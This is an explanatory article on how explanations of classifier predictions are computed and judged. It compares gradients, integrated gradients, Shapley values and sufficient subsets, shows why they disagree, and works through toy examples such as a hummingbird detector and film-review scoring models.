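# Explaining a classifier's prediction when no single explanation is correct, and when the target concept is absent

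## What is an explanation of a prediction, and what could make it correct?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might name the animal in a photograph or label a scan "tumour" or "no tumour". Most current classifiers for images and text are neural networks, which compute their output from a very large number of numerical weights, adjusted by training on labelled examples. Anyone with access to the network can inspect the weights, but nobody can tell from them why a particular photograph got its label. An explainer is a method that takes a trained model and a single input and returns an explanation of the model's output for that input. Developers use explainers to look for faults in their models. Explanations also matter legally, because many people argue that someone whom an algorithm turns down for a loan or a university place has a right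 to one (described in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers, but they have had much more trouble agreeing on what would make an explanation correct.

In mathematical terms a classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the features, which for an image are the brightness values of its pixels. Its output is a list of raw scores, one for each class, known as logits. The softmax formula,

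$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},$$

converts the logit $S_c$ of each class $c$ into a probability, and the class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label. Explainers usually work on the logit of one class, written $f(x)$ below, and leave the probability aside. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason when they generated images typical of a class: a probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes have fallen.

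Suppose a toy hummingbird detector takes only two features from a photograph, the brightness $x_1$ of the patch where a bird would be and the brightness $x_2$ of the patch where a nectar feeder hangs. Both run from 0 (black) to 1. The logit for "hummingbird" is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$, and the logit for "no hummingbird" is always 0. A photograph with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$ gets a logit of 1.4 and a probability of about 0.80, so the label is "hummingbird".

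### Five kinds of explanation

Most explainers return an attribution, a list with one number per feature that gives the feature's contribution to the output. Over an image, such a list makes a heatmap, the saliency map. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient measures how fast the score would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues computed it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network and mapped its absolute value. In the toy detector, the gradient is 1 for the bird patch and 3 for the feeder patch in every photograph.

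A steep slope does not mean that a feature supplied much of the score in this particular image. If the feeder patch were nearly black, at $x_2 = 0.1$, its gradient would still be 3, yet it would add only 0.3 to the logit. Gradient times input,

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

takes the actual value into account. Its question is how much of the score this feature supplies, on the assumption that the slope at $x$ holds all the way down to zero. For the photograph above it gives 1 to the bird and 2.4 to the feeder. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, treat this as a difference in kind. Gradients describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, while methods that multiply by the input describe a feature's effect compared with some other input.

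The assumption about the slope often fails, because a network's response can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero as well, although the output would be 0 and not 1 without the feature. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a reference input $x'$ that stands for "no information" and averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

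$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The attribution now measures how much of the change in score comes through this feature as the whole input moves gradually from the reference to its actual value. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature's attribution is their product, 1, which is the whole change in the output. Under mild conditions on differentiability, the attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

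Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Write $v(S)$ for the model's score when the features in a set $S$ have their actual values and all the others have reference values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

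where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The weights look forbidding but have a plain meaning: they are the chance that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. So the question is how much this feature adds on average, over all the orders in which the features could arrive. In the toy detector, with a black reference, the bird patch lifts the logit from −2 to −1 if it arrives before the feeder, and from 0.4 to 1.4 if it arrives after. It adds 1 both times, so its Shapley value is 1. Shapley values satisfy completeness too. The obstacle is cost, since the sum runs over every subset of features, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. The widely used SHAP family of explainers mostly relies on approximations, though for models built from decision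 trees an exact calculation is fast.

A minimal sufficient subset is a different sort of object, since it is a piece of the input and carries no numbers. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start from a threshold $\tau$ that the score must reach for the decision in question. Let $x_S$ be the input with everything outside $S$ masked. Then $S$ is a minimal sufficient subset if

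$$f(x_S) \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_{S'}) < \tau \ \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S .$$

This kind of explanation identifies a part of the input that would be enough, by itself, for the same decision. A real image again has too many subsets to check, so Carter and colleagues mask one feature at a time, always the one whose loss lowers the score least, and then restore features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The toy photograph has only two patches, so we can try each one. The classifier predicts "hummingbird" when the logit is above 0. The feeder alone gives 0.4 and the bird alone gives −1, so the feeder is the minimal sufficient subset.

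On this detector, integrated gradients and Shapley values, both computed with a black reference, give the same values as gradient times input because the detector's formula is linear. On real networks, the methods regularly give different values.

### The reference input

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every feature, so to measure what a feature contributed, one has to choose a value to replace it. These replacement values make up the reference input, which many papers call the baseline. Integrated gradients start from the reference input, Shapley values use it to fill in absent features, and minimal sufficient subsets use it as the mask. Gradient times input also uses one implicitly, since it equals integrated gradients with an all-zero reference and a single step. Of the five methods, only the plain gradient has no reference input.

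Sundararajan and colleagues defend the idea by analogy with ordinary blame. When we hold a cause responsible for an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, they propose a black image to represent this absence. They advise developers to check that the reference has a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as a division of the score itself. In the toy detector, the input has a logit of 1.4 and the black reference has a logit of −2, so the two attributions, 1 and 2.4, add up to the difference of 3.4. A mid-grey reference, with both patches at 0.5, has a logit of exactly 0, so the attributions become 0.5 and 0.9 and add up to the input's logit of 1.4.

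Neither choice is a mistake. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024), which defines sufficient image regions much as Carter and colleagues do, says there is no single way to determine the reference. Carter and colleagues mask with the average value of each feature because they found that zeros moved the predictions more, and a masked value is supposed to carry no information. A black reference is also a problem when parts of the object are black. Any pixel that is already black has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets no credit under integrated gradients, even if the bird's dark throat is what identifies it. Other options include a blurred copy of the image or an average over many real images.

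### Three things called "ground truth"

In machine learning, ground truth is an independent standard for judging whether an answer is correct. A photograph's label usually has such a standard, because the photograph either contains a hummingbird or does not. For explanations, the term has meant three quite different things.

One standard is a human annotation. Somebody draws a box or an outline around the object, and a tester measures how much of the saliency map falls inside it. When saliency maps were first introduced, Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect the pixels with large gradients to match the object's location. They entered their maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects and had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, a system trained for that task. This was a respectable result for a method that was not trained on locations. But agreement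 with an annotation is weaker as a standard for explanations, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classifies such comparisons as tests of plausibility to humans and not of fidelity to the model.

An explanation can also be judged against a rule that somebody knows because they built the data or the model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses images in which a circle, square or triangle lies on a cluttered background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, so that only the shape predicts the class. *XAI-Units* (2025) specifies the models themselves and the attributions they should receive relative to a reference. Both approaches make it possible to detect an explainer's errors, but a network trained on the shape images may have learned something other than the rule in the data.

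That leaves the facts about how the trained model responds, such as what the logit would be if the feeder patch were grey or the bird were gone. Anyone who can run the model can find these exactly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the process that generated the data from the behaviour of the model, and holds that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on a correlation that its developers would rather it did not. This seems right, because a person who asks why the detector predicted "hummingbird" wants to know about the detector.

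The annotation can contradict the model's responses. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In the "hummingbird" class, 15 per cent of the training images show a bird feeder and another 15 per cent show part of one. The researchers collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four different ImageNet models labelled them "hummingbird". Some of the pictures had bees on the feeder, and the models still chose "hummingbird" over "bee", which is also an ImageNet class. In a photograph with both a bird and a feeder, the annotator's box goes around the bird. An explanation that is faithful to the model has to give the feeder much of the credit, so a test based on the box will mark it down. A map with all its weight on the bird would pass the test but would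 mislead the user.

More recent models also rely on backgrounds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about images, wrongly identified an object as present in 56 to 65 per cent of test pictures that kept only the object's usual surroundings or cues.

An explainer's score against human annotations may reveal little about the explainer. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from the network's late layers. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the heatmaps had a hit rate of 0.11 against outlines drawn by radiologists. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to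 move its heatmaps inside the outlines. The hit rate rose to 0.58, while the network's accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stayed at 0.84. Fine-tuning in the opposite direction lowered the hit rate to 0.03, with an accuracy of 0.83. The explainer was Grad-CAM throughout, so the differences in score came from the networks. The fine-tuning may have changed which pixels the network relies on, or only what Grad-CAM displays, and the hit rate is not enough to determine which.

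A single odd saliency map is ambiguous in the same way. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labels a photograph of a dog behind a book "greyhound", and Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The explainer may have failed, or the network may have responded to the book. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that visual inspection cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

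### What the model's responses leave open

If the model's responses are the right standard, that standard is fully determined. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, and the trained network assigns a definite logit to each of the $256^{150{,}528}$ possible images. A table of all those logits would be a complete and correct account of the model's behaviour, but it would be useless to a person, so every explainer returns something far shorter.

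A shortened explanation leaves things out, and Günther and colleagues describe how much by considering all the functions that give the same output as $f$ for the input $x$. An explanation narrows this set to the functions that would have received the same explanation, and usually many remain. For instance, adding $10(x_1 - 1)^2$ to the toy detector's logit changes neither the logit nor the gradient at the photograph, but the altered detector gives a black image a logit of 8 and labels it "hummingbird" with high confidence.

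The table of responses does not determine which parts of it a summary should keep. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that for complicated functions a "true internal reason" for a decision generally does not exist, and that even experts who examined the function closely could not find one. On this view, there is no mathematically unique way to divide a decision among the features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion, that some models and inputs have more than one ground-truth explanation, and that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets are meant to capture different ones.

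Even the toy detector, which has two features and a one-line formula, has this problem. The photograph's logit is 3.4 points higher than a black image's, and the feeder accounts for 2.4 of those points. The logit is 1.4 points higher than a grey image's, and the feeder accounts for 0.9 of those. A slight brightening of the feeder patch raises the logit three times as much as the same brightening of the bird, and the feeder alone would have been enough for the label. All four statements are true of the same prediction, and running the detector on more photographs will not show which one is *the* explanation.

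## Why do different methods give different answers about the same prediction?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the toy hummingbird detector the same attributions because its formula is linear. The methods often differ widely on neural networks, which are not linear. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad ran several explainers on one image classifier over thousands of images. On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects, the overlap between the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME, another popular explainer, was often below 0.4, where 1 means identical regions. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both methods ranked the features in the same order.

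Some of this disagreement is approximation error, since LIME and most versions of SHAP use a random sample of altered inputs. But methods can also disagree when every calculation is exact. This is easiest to see in a model small enough to understand completely.

### One review, two correct explanations

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that scores film reviews. A review scores 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0, the neutral score. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" therefore scores 0.9.

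To find the Shapley values, we start from an empty review and add the words one at a time, in every possible order. Only "nice", "very" and "good" change the score, so the other words get a value of 0 and only the six orders of these three matter.

| Order of arrival | "nice" adds | "very" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
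| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.417 |

In the last of the six orders, for instance, "good" raises the score from 0 to 0.6, "very" raises it to 0.9, and "nice" then changes nothing. Each word's average change across the six orders is its Shapley value (Camburu and colleagues truncate the value for "very" to 0.116). Apart from rounding, the values add up to 0.9.

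The minimal sufficient subset is easier to find. It is {"very", "good"}, because the two words together score 0.9, while "very" alone scores 0 and "good" alone scores 0.6.

"Nice" has a Shapley value about three times that of "very", yet the sufficient subset includes "very" and leaves out "nice". Both explanations are correct. Adding "nice" raises the model's score a lot in most partial versions of the review, and the Shapley value averages those changes. In the full review "nice" is redundant, because "very good" is enough to produce the 0.9 without it. Users should get the subset if they ask which words were enough for that score, and the Shapley values if they ask how much each word tends to add.

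Either explanation can mislead someone who has only that one. Suppose a model scores the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" at 0.7, and would give the same score to "nice" alone. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", so a reader might think the model needed both words. A different model, which gave 0.7 for both words together, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone, would have the same Shapley values. But the sufficient subset would be {"nice"} for the first model and {"nice", "good"} for the second.

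Sufficient subsets have the opposite weakness, because they can leave out words that the model counted. Another model in Camburu and colleagues' paper adds up scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. A review with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" gets 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, which omits the smell and the taste because their scores cancel out. The Shapley values include both, but "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model weighs the two aspects equally. Camburu and colleagues suggest providing both explanations, from which users could at least infer the cancellation.

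Two attribution methods can disagree even when both return a list of numbers, start from the same reference input and divide the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which outputs the smaller of two numbers. If the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1, so each method has a total of 1 to divide. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the reference to the input. Along this line $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so the output rises only through $x_1$, which gets the whole 1. Shapley values instead change the features from 0 to their input values one at a time, and average each feature's contribution over both possible orders. In either order, the first change adds nothing because the other feature is still 0, and the second adds 1, so each feature gets ½ on average.

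The first result suits someone who wants to know which input is limiting the output. It is a poor guide for someone who wants to know whether $x_2$ was needed, because it gives $x_2$ no credit even though the output would have been 0 without it. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, yet they wrote that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

### Five choices that fix an attribution

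Sarpong and Commey trace these disagreements to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path, the neighbourhood, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. No method needs all five, but every additive attribution depends on at least one.

The Shapley formula needs a score $v(S)$ for every set of features, and the calculations so far have overwritten the missing features with reference values. Another method uses a conditional expectation, which averages the model's output over the data that share the known values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where the two methods disagree. The model is $f(x, y) = y^2$. In the data, $x$ and $y$ are very rarely both 5, and otherwise $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 equally often. The prediction for (5, 5) is 25 and the average prediction is about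 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the features. Since $y$ is always 5 when $x$ is 5, the conditional expectation is 25 given either feature alone, and each gets 11.25. With overwriting, $x$ gets 0 because the model ignores it.

The same thing happened with a real dataset. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the dataset's ten features, and the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for unfairness could conclude that it uses a feature when it doesn't.

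A drawback of overwriting is that it runs the model on inputs nobody would write. One model in Camburu and colleagues scores only the smell of a beer and assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3, purely because of "peculiar". But when "Tastes" is masked, the model assigns "horrible" to "smell". As a result, "horrible" gets a Shapley value of −0.14 and "peculiar" gets −0.13, although "horrible" had no effect on the score of the actual review. Researchers still argue about which definition to prefer. Overwriting seems the better default for finding out what the model itself computes, provided that users remember that the values come partly from inputs nobody would write.

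Integrated gradients can divide the same total between features differently depending on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the reference (0, 0), both features rise together. The slope for $x_1$ at each point on the line equals the current value of $x_2$, which averages ½, and the slope for $x_2$ likewise equals $x_1$, so the attributions are (½, ½). From the reference (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, and its slope is 1 the whole way, so the attributions are (0, 1). The output is 0 at both references, so both satisfy the usual advice to pick a reference with a score near zero. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, counts differences caused by settings within a single method as part of the same disagreement problem.

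Then there is the path. Integrated gradients use a straight line, but any path $\gamma$ from the reference to the input gives an attribution,

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha ,$$

and for a given pair of endpoints the attributions always add up to the same total. How they divide it depends on the route. In the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ to 3 gives all the credit to $x_2$. The opposite order gives it all to $x_1$. Shapley values are the average over these routes, with one feature changing at a time, which explains the equal split.

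LIME's attributions depend on its choice of neighbourhood, meaning which altered copies of the input it uses and how much weight each one gets. It records the model's output for each copy and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. In the film review with "nice" and "very good", keeping or masking each of the three important words produces eight versions. A linear fit that weights all eight equally gives "nice" 0.375. A fit to only the full review and the three versions with one word missing gives "nice" 0, and "very" and "good" 0.2 each. One weighting of the eight versions reproduces the Shapley values exactly, and a widely used version of SHAP is based on it.

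Finally, some explainers pass the output score back through the network, layer by layer. In layer-wise relevance propagation, each neuron divides the credit it received among its inputs without changing the total. Suppose a neuron has 2 points of credit and two inputs, which contributed +3 and −1 to its value. A proportional rule passes back 3 and −1, while a rule that doubles positive contributions before dividing passes back 2.4 and −0.4.

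When two methods that differ in these choices disagree, we can still learn something about the model. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same reference must agree. So if exact calculations disagree, the features interact somewhere in the model. Sarpong and Commey therefore go a little too far when they conclude that such disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. However, the disagreement cannot show that one of the two methods has failed.

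### Can axioms settle the matter?

Some of these choices may lead to results that nobody should accept. In this field, an axiom is a property that a method must have for every model and every input. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate errors in the explanation method from errors in the model or side effects of altering an image. If only one method satisfied a reasonable set of axioms, there would be little reason to disagree about which method to use.

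Shapley proved a theorem of this kind in 1953. Suppose $v$ assigns a score to every set of features and 0 to the empty set. The features' shares must add up to the score of the full set. Features that always add the same amount must get equal shares. A feature that never adds anything must get 0 (the dummy axiom). If $v$ is a weighted sum of two other score functions, the shares must be the same weighted sum of the shares for those functions (linearity). Only the Shapley values satisfy all four axioms.

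The proof rests on very simple score functions. Let $u_T$ be 1 if every feature in the set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ never add anything and get 0, while those inside $T$ are interchangeable and must split the 1 equally. Any $v$ is a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity determines the rest. For the film review with the score of 0.9,

$$v = 0.6\,u_{\text{good}} + 0.7\,u_{\text{nice}} + 0.3\,u_{\text{very, good}} - 0.6\,u_{\text{good, nice}} - 0.1\,u_{\text{very, good, nice}} .$$

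"Good" gets 0.6, half of 0.3, half of −0.6 and a third of −0.1, which comes to 0.417, as in the table.

The theorem applies only after someone has chosen $v$, and that choice includes a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. In the $y^2$ example, the conditional method satisfies all four axioms. The unused feature $x$ is a dummy in the model $f$ but not in $v$, because learning $x$ changes the expected output. Sundararajan and Najmi say that because absence can be defined in many ways, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as an argument for one method. They prefer to replace missing features with values from a single reference input and to state the axioms for the model itself. This removes the anomaly, but someone must still choose the reference input.

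Sundararajan and colleagues' original argument for the integrated gradients theorem made two claims. The first was that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance (equal attributions for networks that compute the same function). The second was that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to both. For instance, a path that is straight whenever two features have equal values and equal references, and bends in all other cases, still treats symmetric features alike.

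Their repairs need more axioms. For the first step, they require that no attribution be negative if moving the features towards their actual values never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this still include averages over many paths. For the second step, they add that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions. Integrated gradients is then the only remaining method that uses a single path on which no feature reverses direction. Shapley values satisfy all the other axioms on this list, so only the single-path requirement excludes them.

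A further theorem in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replaces that requirement with proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, credit must be proportional to the features' values. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ equals 64 at (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the features 16 and 48, which matches their 1 to 3 ratio, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45. Proportionality comes from economics, where it is a sensible rule for paying investors who put different amounts into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it makes more sense there than in machine learning.

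Two methods that disagree about $\min(x_1, x_2)$ each have a correct uniqueness theorem. A uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the method, so anyone who finds the method's results unacceptable has a reason to reject one of the axioms. Showing that the axioms are right for a given purpose takes a separate argument.

Defenders of the axioms argue that completeness gives attributions a meaning, because an attribution of 0.4 is then 0.4 points of the score. This is useful when the score itself matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. They also argue that a feature the model ignores should get an attribution of zero. Linearity ensures that if a model is the average of two others, its attributions are the average of theirs. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an attribution as a forced simplification of the model into a linear one, and argue that this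 should preserve any linear structure the model already has. Axioms have also exposed defects in attribution methods. For example, the plain gradient can assign zero to a feature that changed the output from 0 to 1.

Linearity is the axiom most open to dispute. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should be additive when features interact. It concerns how much a variable improves prediction across a population, but the question also applies to single predictions. In the film review, the interaction between "good" and "nice" is −0.6 because "good" has no effect on the model's output when "nice" is present. The Shapley axioms require splitting this loss equally between the two words, but nothing in the model's rules corresponds to an equal split.

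Intuition does not help much either. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, asked people to divide a payment that depended on the highest of three players' scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. All the participants answered 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values, whereas integrated gradients with a zero reference give 5, 0 and 0. Camburu and colleagues point out that the number of participants and their instructions were not reported. The example is also about fair pay, and people may have different intuitions about explanation. For the function $x_1^{100} x_2$, with a zero reference and both features at 2, intuition may well favor integrated gradients, which give 100 times as much credit to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Shapley values split the credit equally, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive.

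A harsher criticism is that Shapley values can be zero for features that matter. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes early advocates who held that the axioms together ensure that any effect of a feature will show up in its contribution. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a feature that is crucial to the prediction has a Shapley value of 0. For example, if a word raises the score by 0.3 when it is added before another word and lowers it by 0.3 when it is added after, its average contribution is 0, although it changed the score both times. Shapley values can be defended as a different measure from relevance, but only by giving up the advocates' claim. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature with no influence gets 0, but features with influence can get 0 too.

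*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) therefore advises against these values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Some of the defenders come close to this position. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is unlikely to be a single best attribution method, and they treat the special axioms of integrated gradients as a guide to when that method is preferable. Sarpong and Commey also cite an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which states that no method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones. Used this way, axioms are a good means of stating which properties a user wants in an explanation, but they don't give the user a basis for choosing those properties.

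### "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?"

All five choices follow an earlier choice of which number to explain. So far, that number has been the score of a single class. But a user who asks why a photograph was labelled "husky" may have an alternative label in mind, and the best explanation depends on that alternative.

Suppose a classifier's logit for "husky" gets 3 points from the dog-shaped body in a photograph and 1 point from the pointed ears. Its logit for "shih-tzu" gets 3 points from the body and −1 from the ears. For "why husky?", the body is the main reason. For "why husky and not shih-tzu?", the natural quantity to explain is the difference between the two logits, which also determines the ratio of the two probabilities:

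$$\log \frac{P_{\text{husky}}}{P_{\text{shih-tzu}}} = S_{\text{husky}} - S_{\text{shih-tzu}} .$$

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear, so with the same reference input, we can get the attributions for the difference between two outputs by subtracting one output's attributions from the other's. The body gets 0 and the ears get 2. Both maps would be accurate, but they would highlight different parts of the dog.

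*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) builds a taxonomy on this distinction. In it, "why husky?" is a pointwise question and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" is a contrastive one. A second axis is how broad the classes are, as in "why dog?" or "why car and not truck?". Some cases are mixed, such as "why husky and not another dog?". A map that highlights fur texture may answer the shih-tzu question well, but it is of little use to someone asking why the label was not "cat".

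Elisha and colleagues also propose four new measures, which cover contrastive questions and questions about whole groups of classes. For a contrast between two classes, they black out the most highlighted pixels in steps, from 10 to 90 per cent of the image, and record how the gap between the two classes' probabilities changes. With a standard network on ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 13.48, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.64, and iterated integrated attributions came first with 25.07. On an older contrastive measure, iterated integrated attributions came third, behind Grad-CAM and another related method. Elisha and colleagues think this suggests that the older measure undervalues focused maps. Separately, they object that it relies on unstable thresholds. But three of the four authors had helped to develop iterated integrated attributions, so its lower rank on the older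 measure is weak evidence that the measure is flawed.

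## Why can a single definition yield several explanations?

The disagreements so far came from different definitions of an explanation. Settling on one definition removes them, but several explanations of the same prediction can still fully satisfy that definition.

The simplest case is when an explanation is defined as a minimal sufficient subset of the input, because an input can contain several such subsets. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives the example of an election in which three people, A, B and C, can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. If all three vote for the candidate, each vote is sufficient on its own, so {A}, {B} and {C} are all minimal sufficient subsets. Similarly, if a classifier outputs 1 whenever at least one of three pixels is bright, and all three are bright in the image, each pixel on its own is a minimal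 sufficient subset.

A stricter definition can give a unique explanation here. Chockler and Halpern discuss one by Mothilal and colleagues, which requires an explanation to also contain a complete set of votes that would have had to change for the candidate to lose. All three votes would have had to change, so {A, B, C} becomes the only explanation. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable. In their example of a cat photograph, the ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Under the stricter definition, only all of these together count as an explanation, so the user would not learn that the ears and nose were enough.

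### Several sufficient parts of one photograph

The number of explanations can be enormous. No minimal sufficient subset can contain another, since the larger one would not be minimal, and a theorem about such families of sets limits their number to

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

for an image of $n$ pixels. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, show that an image can reach this limit. Their example is a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. If the whole image is green, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient subset. An image of four pixels then has 6 explanations, and an image of 20 pixels has 184,756.

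Most of these explanations would look alike to a person. Chockler and colleagues cut a photograph of a dog into thin horizontal strips and made one version from the odd strips and another from the even ones. The two versions share no part of the dog, yet people see the same dog in both. Their tool, MultiReX, therefore looks for sufficient parts in different places in the image.

MultiReX first ranks the pixels by their responsibility for the label. A pixel's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other pixels that must be masked before masking that pixel changes the label. In the election, A's vote makes a difference only after B's and C's votes are removed, so $k = 2$ and each vote has a responsibility of 1/3. Exact values would take too long to compute for a photograph, so the tool estimates them for squares and divides the important squares further. It then masks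 everything outside a small circle at a random position and runs the classifier. If the top label differs from the original, the tool enlarges the circle a few times and then moves it, favoring areas of high responsibility. When the label matches, the tool trims the least responsible pixels as long as the label stays the same. It repeats the search, ten times by default, and keeps a collection of parts that do not overlap.

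In a study first released in 2023, Chockler and colleagues ran this search on VGG19, an image classifier from 2014, using 3,923 photographs from ImageNet. They found one sufficient part in 151 photographs, two in 2,707, three in 826, and four or more in 239. So about 96 per cent of the photographs had at least two non-overlapping parts that were each enough for the original label.

The search is approximate, but any error from this probably makes the 96 per cent figure too low. The tool runs the classifier on every part it reports, which confirms that each is sufficient, but it may miss others. An older tool, SAG, found several parts in only 11 per cent of the photographs under the same rule, but it returned nothing for nearly 80 per cent of them. Where it did return something, it found several parts a little more than half the time. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used one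 rather old network. It also accepted a part whenever the original label ranked first, however low its probability, and a stricter threshold would probably lower the figure.

A second explanation can be useful, as a photograph of a tennis player shows. VGG19 labels it "tennis racket", and the first sufficient part is a piece of the racket. The second is the player's shorts. When everything except the shorts is masked, the network's top label is still "tennis racket". A developer who saw only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect a fault.

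### Reruns of the same explainer

Shapley values are unique once someone has chosen a score for every set of features, so they do not have this kind of multiplicity. The usual software for computing them can still give different results each time. To score a set of features, SHAP commonly fills in the features outside the set with values from other cases, called the background data, and averages the model's output. Using all the training data would be slow, so people often draw around 100 rows at random, and the average depends on which rows they draw.

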